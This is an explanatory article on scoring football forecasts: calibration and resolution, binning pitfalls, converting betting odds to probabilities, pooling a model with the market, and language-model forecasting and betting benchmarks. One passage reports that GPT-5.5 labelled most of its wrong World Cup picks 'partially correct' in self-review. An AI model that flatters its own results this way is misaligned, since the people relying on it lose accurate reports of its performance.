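The random forecaster has the same calibration error as the one who said 60 and 40 percent. If every forecast in an even contest is close to 50 percent, the calibration error will be small whether or not the forecaster has any skill. The forecaster who said 70 and 30 percent has as much resolution as the one who said 60 and 40, but scores worse than a constant 50 percent because those probabilities are too extreme.

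Siegert also shows that reliability and resolution are differences between Brier scores. If the 60 and 40 percent forecasts are changed to 58 and 42 to match the results, the score falls from 0.2440 to 0.2436. That improvement of 0.0004 is the reliability term. The resolution term is the difference between 0.2436 and the base-rate forecast's score of 0.25.

With log loss, the same approach gives the example a reliability of 0.0012 bits and a resolution of 0.0185 bits. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) proves that every proper score can be split this way, and that being better informed, in a formally defined sense, improves the resolution term.

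### The goals model and the betting market

Pitcan measured calibration for the 2,660 Serie A test matches, using ten bins for each outcome. The slope and intercept are for home wins.

| Forecaster | ECE, home win | ECE, draw | ECE, away win | Slope | Intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goals model | 0.0208 | 0.0151 | 0.0270 | 0.995 | −0.054 |
| Betting market | 0.0285 | 0.0095 | 0.0253 | 1.103 | −0.090 |
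| Base rates | 0.0164 | 0.0102 | 0.0062 | 0.191 | −0.321 |

The goals model's slope is almost exactly 1, while the market's slope suggests mild underconfidence. Yet the market's three-outcome Brier score was better by 0.0145. Pitcan attributes this to sharper forecasts, which separated the matches better. The calibration errors support that explanation. At one to three points, they add only about 0.001 or 0.002 to a Brier score, so a difference in calibration is unlikely to explain much of the market's lead.

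The market's underconfidence is also uncertain. Pitcan gives no margin of error for the slope, but a rough calculation puts its standard error at about 0.05, so 1.103 is only about two standard errors above 1. Because of the intercept, the fitted correction is much larger for home underdogs than for strong home favourites. The slope and intercept together change a 20 percent forecast for the home side to 16.5 percent, but an 80 percent forecast only to 80.8 percent.

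The base-rate forecaster has the lowest calibration error for both home and away wins, though it uses no information about the teams. Its forecasts change slightly as new results come in. A rise in its home-win forecast from 41 to 43 percent is associated with a rise of only about 0.4 percentage points in the actual home-win rate (a slope of 0.191). This slope is imprecise because the forecasts vary so little, but the forecaster's poor Brier score confirms that it has little resolution.

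### Better forecasts with worse calibration

A predictor can improve overall while its calibration gets worse. *A market-initialised accelerated failure time model for in-play football forecasting* shows this for forecasts made during 280 Premier League matches. Its main model simulates the rest of a match from the current score, the time since the last goal, red cards and shots. One version of the model estimates the teams' strengths from past matches, and the other takes them from betting prices just before kickoff.

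| Forecaster | Reliability | Resolution | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strengths from past matches | 0.00062 | 0.0826 | 0.018 | 0.1397 |
| Strengths from betting prices | 0.00095 | 0.0848 | 0.022 | 0.1374 |
| Betting prices during the match | 0.00047 | 0.0886 | 0.013 | 0.1330 |

Estimating the teams' strengths from betting prices raised resolution by 0.0022 and worsened reliability by only 0.00033, so the Brier score improved. A developer who chose between the two versions by ECE would have kept the one without betting prices, which had the worse Brier score.

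These resolution figures are not comparable with those for pre-match forecasts. The study made a new forecast every minute, and a team leading 3–0 near the end is almost certain to win. It also pooled home wins, draws and away wins. Exactly one of the three happens in each match, so the overall frequency is one third and the uncertainty is 1/3 × 2/3, or 0.2222, for every model.

The three terms in the table don't add up exactly to the Brier scores. For the version that uses betting prices, they give 0.1384 instead of 0.1374. Siegert explains that binning replaces each forecast with its bin's average, and these averages score differently from the original forecasts. Here the mismatch is as large as the reliability term, so small differences in reliability deserve caution. The 27,710 forecasts also come from only 280 matches, so they supply much less evidence than the same number of independent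 forecasts would.

### How the choice of bins affects the result

The number of bins can drastically change how a reliability diagram looks. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) shows this with three diagrams of the same set of fewer than 100 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, drawn with 9, 10 and 11 equal-width bins. *V-ECE* (2026) notes that expected calibration error (ECE) also depends on the number and placement of the bins.

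Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out within a bin. Suppose half the forecasts in the 50 to 60 percent bin are 51 percent, for outcomes that happen 57 percent of the time, and the other half are 59 percent, for outcomes that happen 53 percent of the time. The average forecast and the observed share are both 55 percent, so the diagram shows no error. This is easy to miss in an even contest, where nearly all the forecasts may fall into the two bins on either side of 50 percent. Bins with equal numbers of matches divide this narrow range more finely.

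Too many bins make luck look like information. If every forecast has its own bin, the observed share in each bin is 0 or 100 percent, so the resolution equals the uncertainty, and even random numbers appear to predict every result. According to *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026), the bias in a squared version of the calibration error fades only if the number of bins grows more slowly than the number of matches. The paper cites a proposal to use the cube root of the number of matches, under which 2,660 matches would justify only about three times as many bins as 104.

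Dimitriadis and colleagues set the bins from the data, assuming only that a higher forecast should never go with a lower observed frequency. Their method, isotonic regression, sorts the forecasts and merges neighbouring groups until the observed frequency no longer falls anywhere as the forecast rises. Everyone who uses it on the same data gets the same diagram.

Diniz and colleagues avoided bins by fitting smooth curves to forecasts from five models for 1,710 Brazilian league matches. The curves for three models were close to the diagonal, while the other two models gave probabilities that were too high for the most frequent events. One of those two, the Lee model, had a Brier score of 0.629, almost the same as the 0.628 of a well-calibrated model. The Lee model probably had slightly more resolution, which made up for its poorer calibration.

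### Judging calibration from 104 matches

Even perfectly calibrated forecasts have some calibration error in a finite sample. For probabilities near 50 percent, chance produces an average gap of about 0.4/√*m* between the forecast and the observed frequency in a bin of *m* matches. With 104 matches in five equal bins, that is nearly nine percentage points. With 2,660 matches in ten equal bins, it is about 2.4 points, so Pitcan's home-win errors of 2.1 and 2.9 points are weak evidence against either the model or the market. The base-rate forecaster's home-win forecasts probably all fell into one bin, where chance would produce a gap of only about 0.8 points, so comparing its ECE with the others is unfair.

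Luck inflates resolution as well. Over 104 games with two equally likely outcomes, a forecaster who knows nothing would have a resolution of about 0.0096 with five equal bins. That is more than the 0.0064 in the red and blue example, where the signal was real. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* warns that the decomposition of a sample overstates how much recalibration could improve the score. Luck increases the reliability term by a similar amount, so the two errors largely cancel in the Brier score. A significance test should therefore use the Brier score itself.

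Draws at the 2026 World Cup show how hard it is to judge even a simple gap. On average, the seven language models tested by Schröder and colleagues gave draws a 24.7 percent chance, while 27.9 percent of matches were drawn. Over 104 matches, that is about 26 expected draws against 29 actual ones. The 95 percent interval for the gap runs from 12.5 points too low to 4.9 points too high, and the *p*-value is 0.461, so the results don't establish that the models underrated draws.

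If the models really underrate draws by 3.2 points, a two-sided test would need about 1,500 matches, or 14 World Cups, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. The gap also depends on how the results were counted, and would be only 1.3 points with the 27 draws that Wang, Bian and colleagues report.

Dimitriadis and colleagues recommend adding consistency bands to a reliability diagram to show how much the curve could vary by chance. The analyst assumes that every stated probability is correct, draws a random result for each match and redraws the curve. Repeating this many times gives the range in which a calibrated forecaster's curve would usually fall. If the real curve lies inside the bands, it is no evidence of miscalibration, but with 104 matches the bands are so wide that a badly calibrated forecaster's curve could also lie inside them.

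### Checking every outcome

Many studies check only the probability of the pick, which Lane describes as the most common form of calibration. In football this leaves out two of the three probabilities. Suppose a forecaster gives a home win 45 percent, a draw 35 and an away win 20, and the true chances are 45, 25 and 30. The pick's probability is right, but the other two are each off by ten points.

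Errors can also cancel between outcomes. If home favourites with a 50 percent forecast win 45 percent of the time, and an equal number of away favourites with the same forecast win 55 percent, the two groups look perfectly calibrated when pooled. Separate diagrams for home wins, draws and away wins would show both errors. Even these don't guarantee that all three probabilities are right at once for each kind of match. Checking that stricter standard takes far more data.

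### What recalibration can and cannot do

Recalibration replaces each stated probability with one that better fits past results. If outcomes with a 70 percent forecast have happened 58 percent of the time, the forecaster can say 58 percent in future. There are several ways to estimate the correction:

- Logistic recalibration applies the slope and intercept described above.
- Temperature scaling raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales them to total 100 percent. A temperature *T* above 1 moves the probabilities closer together, and one below 1 moves them further apart.
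- Isotonic regression uses the observed frequencies from its merged groups. According to *Classifier Calibration* (2021), it works well if higher forecasts really do go with higher frequencies, but gives poorer results otherwise.

For the forecaster who said 70 and 30 percent, a temperature of about 2.6 changes the forecasts to 58 and 42 percent. The Brier score improves from 0.2580 to 0.2436, and skill rises from −3.2 to 2.6 percent. Accuracy stays at 58 percent and resolution at 0.0064. Pitcan's goals model had a fitted temperature of 0.99, so it needed almost no correction.

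Recalibration can't create resolution because it uses only the original forecast and no other information about the match. If an even match and a one-sided match were both forecast at 50 percent, they will also get the same recalibrated forecast. At best, recalibration keeps the existing groups of matches separate. It loses resolution if it merges groups that had different outcome frequencies.

Recalibration can raise accuracy, however, when a predictor's forecasts contain useful information but favor the wrong side. Suppose red wins only 42 percent of the games in which the predictor gives it a 60 percent chance, and 58 percent of those in which it gives red a 40 percent chance. The predictor's accuracy is 42 percent, worse than a coin toss, and its slope is −0.80. Its resolution is still 0.0064, because the forecasts separate the games as well as before. Reversing the forecasts raises accuracy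 to 58 percent.

The correction has to come from matches played before the test matches. Replacing each forecast with the frequency observed in the test matches would always make the reliability term zero, even for a predictor whose probabilities would be badly wrong the following season.

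## Comparing the predictor with betting odds

A predictor can beat the base rates and be well calibrated without adding anything to what bettors already know. Betting odds provide a way to check this because they are public, cover most professional matches and imply a probability for every outcome.

### Turning odds into probabilities

Decimal odds are the amount a winning $1 bet pays back, including the stake. The corresponding probability is roughly 1 divided by the odds. For example, at odds of 2.00, a bettor who wins half the time breaks even, so the odds correspond to a probability of 1/2.

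The World Cup match between South Korea and Czechia was close to even. The odds below come from *wc2026 agents*, a public data set of forecasts for the tournament.

| Outcome | Odds | 1/odds (%) | Proportional method (%) | Shin's method (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea win | 2.55 | 39.2 | 37.0 | 37.1 |
| Draw | 3.15 | 31.7 | 29.9 | 29.8 |
| Czechia win | 2.85 | 35.1 | 33.1 | 33.1 |
| Total | – | 106.0 | 100 | 100 |

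The inverse odds add up to 106 percent, and the extra 6 points are the bookmaker's margin. The proportional method removes this margin by dividing each figure by the total, so South Korea's chance becomes 39.2/1.06, or 37.0 percent. If that is the true chance, a $1 bet on South Korea pays back 0.370 × $2.55, or about 94 cents, on average. Bets on the other two outcomes have the same average return, so a bettor with no information beyond the odds loses about 6 percent of each stake on average.

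Shin's method assumes that a share *z* of the betting comes from insiders who know the result. Bookmakers protect themselves by offering shorter odds, especially on outsiders, where a well-informed bet would cost them most. Pitcan gives the formula, in which π is the inverse of an outcome's odds and Π is the sum of the inverses:

probability = [√(*z*² + 4(1 − *z*)π²/Π) − *z*] / [2(1 − *z*)]

The analyst tries different values of *z* until the probabilities add up to 100 percent. For South Korea against Czechia, *z* is about 0.03. In Pitcan's 17,479 sets of Serie A odds, the median *z* was 0.017 and the highest was 0.061.

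The two methods give nearly the same probabilities for an even match but different ones for a lopsided match. When Germany played Curaçao, the odds were 1.04 for a Germany win, 19 for a draw and 34 for a Curaçao win. The proportional method gives Curaçao a 2.8 percent chance of winning, and Shin's gives 1.9 percent. Pitcan prefers Shin's because the proportional method leaves outsiders' probabilities too high, a pattern known as the favourite–longshot bias.

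### Why closing odds are hard to match

Bookmakers change their odds as bets and news arrive, so the closing odds contain more information than the opening odds. According to Pitcan, the sharpest widely published forecast is the closing odds of a bookmaker with low margins and high betting limits. By kickoff the odds can reflect injuries, suspensions and confirmed line-ups, which the goals model does not receive.

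A fair comparison uses odds from about the time of the forecast. If a predictor made its forecasts a day before each match, losing to the closing odds may only show that it lacked the final day's news. Beating the opening odds is easier, and a forecaster who waited for the line-ups might manage it without any special skill.

The analyst also has to know whether the predictor had access to the odds. In a 2018 paper, Pitcan gave classifiers the bookmaker Bet365's odds as inputs, then compared their 53.0 percent accuracy with the betting market's 55.3 percent. Pitcan now considers this a mistake. A program that receives the market's forecast but is less accurate than the market has failed to use some of the information in that forecast.

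Language models with web search can look up the odds. Schröder and colleagues found that models mentioned betting markets or odds in their explanations 60 percentage points more often when they could search. If such a model scores about as well as the market, it may just be repeating the odds.

### Beating the base rates, matching the market, adding to it

These are separate achievements, and a predictor can manage one without the others:

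- **Beating the base rates** shows that the predictor knows something about the teams.
- **Matching the market** shows that its forecasts are about as good as the best public ones.
- **Adding to the market** shows that it knows something the odds leave out.

A program that copies the odds forecasts as well as the market but adds no new information. A physiotherapist who knows which players are secretly injured, but little else about football, might forecast much worse than the market overall. Combining the physiotherapist's forecasts with the odds could still produce better forecasts than the odds alone.

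Pitcan's goals model clearly beats the base rates in Serie A but clearly falls short of the betting market. These results don't show whether the model adds any information to the odds, so Pitcan tested that directly.

### Pooling the goals model with the market

Pitcan combined the two forecasts in a logarithmic pool. For each outcome,

pooled probability ∝ (market probability)^(1 − *w*) × (model probability)^*w*

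The three results are then rescaled to total 100 percent. The weight *w* is the model's share, so the pool equals the market's forecast at *w* = 0 and the model's at *w* = 1.

Suppose the market gives 50, 27 and 23 percent for a home win, a draw and an away win, while the model gives 40, 30 and 30. With *w* at 0.5, the pooled forecast is about 45, 29 and 26 percent.

Pitcan chose the weight that gave the lowest log loss over the 2,280 validation matches, and that weight was 0.000. If the model had useful information that the market lacked, some weight above zero should have improved the forecasts.

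A fitted weight at the edge of the permitted range could be a computing error, so Pitcan also calculated the log loss for weights from 0 to 1. The loss rose steadily with the model's weight in both the validation matches and the later test matches, so fitting the weight to the test results would also have given zero.

Goals are rare and partly due to luck, which might have masked the model's predictive skill. Pitcan therefore built a second version from shots on target, converting them to goals at a single league-wide rate of about 31 percent. On its own, this version was slightly less accurate than the goals model, at 52.9 percent against 53.4 percent.

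| Forecasts in the pool | Weight on market | Weight on goals model | Weight on shots model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals and shots | – | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Market and shots | 1.00 | – | 0.00 |
| All three | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The shots model had a weight of 0.35 when combined with the goals model, so it contained information about the teams that past scores did not. It had a weight of zero when combined with the betting odds, because the odds already included that information.

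Pitcan's test could miss a very small contribution from the goals model, because the weights must add up to 1. Any weight given to the model comes from the market and pulls the forecast towards the model's less extreme probabilities. The market's home-win probabilities were already slightly not extreme enough, so this does some harm even if the model also adds a little new information. When Pitcan allowed negative weights, the best weight for the model in the validation matches was −0.225, which makes the forecast more extreme than the market's. The gain in the test matches was too small to distinguish from luck. Fitting a separate weight for each forecast, with no fixed total, would show more clearly whether the model contributes anything.

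The result also covers only one league and two kinds of public data, and Pitcan notes that leagues with less betting may have less accurate odds.

A model that adds nothing to the odds can still be used to estimate things the odds don't cover, such as how much one result affects a team's chance of avoiding relegation. Pitcan used the goals model to simulate the last twelve matches of Fiorentina's 2025–26 season 20,000 times. Fiorentina avoided relegation in 98.7 percent of the simulations in which they won away at Lecce and 91.4 percent of those in which they lost there. For the home match against Inter, the eventual champions, the figures were 98.8 and 95.5 percent. A coach could use these differences to decide when to rest a tired player. The model would need to be well calibrated for this, but not better than the market.

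### Four language models against a bookmaker

In WC2026-Agents, Ding and colleagues compared language models with betting odds at the 2026 World Cup. About 24 hours before each of the 104 matches, four models searched the web, gave probabilities for the three possible results and decided whether to bet up to $100 of imaginary money. The table shows the three-outcome Brier score and the return, which is the profit or loss as a share of the total staked.

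| Forecaster | Accuracy (%) | Brier score | Log loss | Bets | Bets won (%) | Return (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 66.4 | 0.4705 | 0.806 | 73 | 32.9 | −18.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 68.3 | 0.4729 | 0.814 | 55 | 50.9 | +8.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.4 | 0.4828 | 0.820 | 103 | 63.1 | +3.7 |
| Grok (Expert Mode) | 68.3 | 0.4706 | 0.803 | 104 | 67.3 | +10.3 |
| Betting market | 68.3 | 0.4688 | 0.807 | – | – | – |

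All four models predicted the same result in 92 percent of the matches. In the other 8 percent, one model differed from the other three, and the odds were close to even each time. Because the evidence favoured neither side in those matches, there is little reason to think that the differing model had useful information that the others lacked.

None of the models had a better Brier score than the market, though Claude and Grok had slightly better log losses. The gaps are tiny on either measure, and 104 matches are too few to show which forecaster is better. The models' probabilities for the first-named team also followed the market's closely, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99. The market was mentioned in all of Claude's forecasts and 92 percent of GPT-5.5's. It was mentioned in only 12 percent of Gemini's, but Gemini's probabilities were still similar.

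The models differed much more in how they bet. Claude bet against the market's favourite 58 percent of the time and lost 24 percent of the money staked on those bets. GPT-5.5 and Gemini also lost money when they bet against the favourite. Ding and colleagues conclude that betting against the favourite was unprofitable for every model, but their table shows that Grok made 33 percent on such bets, although it placed only five, too few to show anything either way.

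Bet size also mattered. Grok staked more when it was more confident, while Claude tended to stake more when it was less confident, often on outsiders it rated as underpriced. Gemini staked $84 on average, close to the limit. Betting $100 on the market's favourite in every match would have returned 10 percent and made $1,041, more than any of the models made.

The models also reviewed their forecasts after learning the score. Gemini labeled its wrong picks "incorrect" 86 percent of the time, but GPT-5.5 did so only 36 percent of the time and labeled most of the others "partially correct". A model's review of its own forecasts is therefore a poor substitute for scoring them.

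### Closing odds in LLM-SoccerArena

Schröder and colleagues used a more demanding reference. They took the last available odds before kickoff from 15 to 25 bookmakers per match, removed each bookmaker's margin proportionally and combined the results using medians. They compared the combined odds with forecasts that the seven language models made using web search two hours before kickoff.

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had a Brier score of 0.497, against 0.498 for the closing odds. The 95 percent interval for Gemini's lead was −0.006 to 0.008, so the two were practically level. The other six models scored from 0.500 to 0.529. As in WC2026-Agents, Gemini could have read the odds, and the comparison doesn't test whether its forecasts would improve the odds.

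Ranking by accuracy would have given a different winner. In this tournament, Mistral Large 2512 picked the most results correctly, 65.9 percent against 63.5 percent for the closing odds. But its probabilities were worse, and its Brier score of 0.518 was the second worst of the seven models.

*WorldCupArena* has the most favourable result for language models. Wang, Gui and colleagues report that the best of their 13 systems was slightly more accurate than the betting market on results and exact scores. The best of 13 systems probably did well partly through luck, so its small lead is weak evidence of an advantage.

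### Why the market has two scores for one World Cup

The market's Brier score is 0.469 in WC2026-Agents and 0.498 in LLM-SoccerArena, although both studies cover the same 104 matches. Neither explains the difference. The most likely reason is that WC2026-Agents counted some matches decided in extra time as wins, when they were draws after 90 minutes.

Both studies state a 90-minute rule, but Ding and colleagues describe how they applied it only for matches that went to penalties. Their figures for the knockout rounds seem not to fit a strict version of the rule. The market's favourite advanced in 24 of the 32 matches and, by their count, won within 90 minutes in 23, so only one favourite could have needed longer to go through. Argentina, surely the favourites, needed extra time to beat Cape Verde. Spain also won the final in extra time, with a goal in the 106th minute, according to ABC7 Los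 Angeles' *Spain wins the World Cup by beating Argentina 1-0* (2026). If Spain were the favourites too, at least two favourites needed extra time, which is more than the count allows.

The number of correct picks supports the same conclusion. The market's favourite was right in 71 matches in WC2026-Agents but only 66 in LLM-SoccerArena, and the separate study by Wang, Bian and colleagues implies 67. If five draws were counted as wins for favourites with a 55 percent chance, each would improve the Brier score for that match by about 0.6. This would lower the average over 104 matches by 0.029, which is the whole gap between WC2026-Agents and LLM-SoccerArena.

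This is still an inference. The studies also used different odds, which could account for part of the gap. Most of the odds in WC2026-Agents were opening odds from one bookmaker.

If the explanation is right, the betting returns are also too high, because an ordinary bet on a team to win loses if the match is level after 90 minutes. Counting five winning bets on favourites that were level at that point as losses would cut the profit from always backing the favourite from $1,041 to roughly $175. The explanation would also help explain why favourites seemed to win so much more often than the odds implied. Ding and colleagues found that favourites given a chance of about 48 percent by the odds won 62 percent of the time.

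### What 50 percent accuracy is worth

Whether a bettor makes money depends on both their accuracy and the odds. If a bettor wins a share *p* of bets at decimal odds *o*, the average return per bet is *p* × *o* − 1. The break-even accuracy is therefore 1/*o*.

| Decimal odds | Break-even accuracy (%) | Return at 50 percent accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.50 | 66.7 | −25 |
| 1.91 | 52.4 | −4.5 |
| 2.00 | 50.0 | 0 |
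| 2.50 | 40.0 | +25 |

The odds of 1.91 are typical of point-spread bets, which are common in American football and basketball. A point spread works like the goal handicap in football. If the favourite's spread is 7 points, a bet on the favourite wins only if the favourite wins by more than 7. Bookmakers try to set the spread so that each side has a nearly even chance.

American bookmakers usually write these odds as −110, meaning that a bettor risks $110 to win $100. Someone who wins half of such bets loses $10 for every two bets, and a bettor must win 110/210 of them, or 52.4 percent, to break even. A bettor who wins 55 percent makes an average return of 5 percent. An accuracy of 55 percent would therefore be very good against a point spread, but the same accuracy at picking winners might be worse than always picking the favourite.

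Odds of 2.50 with a 5 percent margin imply that the outsider has about a 38 percent chance, so a bettor who kept winning half of such bets would know far more than the market. In WC2026-Agents, GPT-5.5 won 51 percent of its bets and Gemini won 63 percent, but GPT-5.5 made a higher return because it won at longer odds.

### Accuracy, calibration and the choice of bets

Choosing a betting model by its accuracy alone is risky, because the decision to bet depends on the probability. Suppose a favourite has odds of 1.80, so a bet on it breaks even at 55.6 percent, and its true chance of winning is 54 percent. Two forecasters who give it 54 and 60 percent both pick it to win, so they have the same accuracy. The first does not bet, while the second bets expecting a profit of 8 percent of the stake and loses 2.8 percent on average.

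Good calibration helps prevent this mistake, but a calibrated forecaster can still lose money. Someone who gives every Serie A home team a 44 percent chance is about right on average. If a weak home team has odds of 4.00, this forecaster expects to make 76 percent on the bet. But the market's price reflects the team's weakness and implies a chance of about 24 percent, so the bet probably has a negative expected return.

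People who bet using a forecaster bet on the matches where it disagrees most with the market. To profit, they need it to be right in those matches, and good calibration over the whole season doesn't guarantee that. Pitcan's goals model is well calibrated but received no weight when combined with the market odds, so there is no reason to trust it when its forecast makes a price look good.

Grady and colleagues describe how the gambler Bill Benter dealt with this problem in Hong Kong horse racing. Benter combined the probabilities from a statistical model with those implied by the public's bets before looking for good prices. He also bet less than the Kelly formula's stake, in case the estimated advantage was wrong.

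The same authors show that with fair odds and Kelly betting, the expected growth per match equals the market's expected log loss minus the bettor's. With a margin of 5.3 percent, however, a bettor who spread all their money over the three results would need a log loss more than 0.052 lower than the market's to expect any growth. That is more than twice the market's lead over Pitcan's goals model. Betting only on selected outcomes and keeping the rest in cash reduces the lead required.

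### Language models betting through a season

KellyBench, the test by Grady and colleagues, had five language models bet through the 2023–24 Premier League season. The models, slightly older than those in the World Cup studies, received past results, player statistics and line-ups, and wrote their own prediction programs. On each of about 120 matchdays, they saw the closing odds and could bet on the result or on whether there would be more than 2.5 goals. They had to place at least one bet each matchday, but could stake as little as a penny.

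Every model lost money on average over its five runs. The best, GPT-5.4, had an average return of −8 percent, and several models lost everything in some runs. Only three of the 25 runs ended in profit.

The models could have made these losses even if they had some skill at forecasting football. The bookmaker's margin was about 5.3 percent, so a model that forecast exactly as well as the odds would still have lost about 5 percent of the money it staked. Staking too much can turn such small losses into ruin. Grady and colleagues also asked experts from betting funds to design a scoring guide for the quality of each strategy. The highest-scoring model, Claude Opus 4.6, got only 26.5 percent of the points, and it still lost money on average when given research papers on sports betting.

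### Why profit is a noisy test

Profit depends on a few wins and losses, especially at long odds. If equal bets at decimal odds *o* break even on average, the standard deviation of the return per bet is √(*o* − 1). Over 104 such bets, the standard error of the average return is about 9 percentage points at odds of 1.91, 12 points at 2.50 and 20 points at 5.00.

The returns in WC2026-Agents are weak evidence about who bets well. Claude won about a third of its 73 bets, which suggests typical odds of around 3. At those odds, luck alone would give its return a standard error of roughly 17 percentage points, nearly as large as its 18 percent loss. Unequal stakes increase the uncertainty, because a few big bets can decide the total.

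KellyBench shows the same problem over a full season. The three profitable runs all came from models that lost money on average. Someone who saw only one of those runs could easily have concluded that the model's betting system worked.

Distinguishing a real profit from luck takes many bets. At odds of −110, a test needs about 2,200 bets to have an 80 percent chance of showing that a bettor with a true accuracy of 55 percent beats the break-even rate. The National Football League plays 272 regular-season games a year, so betting on every game would take about eight seasons to reach that number.

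Comparing the predictor's log loss with the market's usually gives an answer sooner than tracking betting profit, since it uses every match and doesn't depend on the size of the bets. If a bettor publishes no probabilities, an analyst can compare the odds of each bet with the closing odds. Someone who bets at 2.10 on a team whose closing odds imply a 50 percent chance, after removing the margin, has an expected return of 5 percent if the closing odds are accurate. This estimate doesn't depend on whether the team wins.
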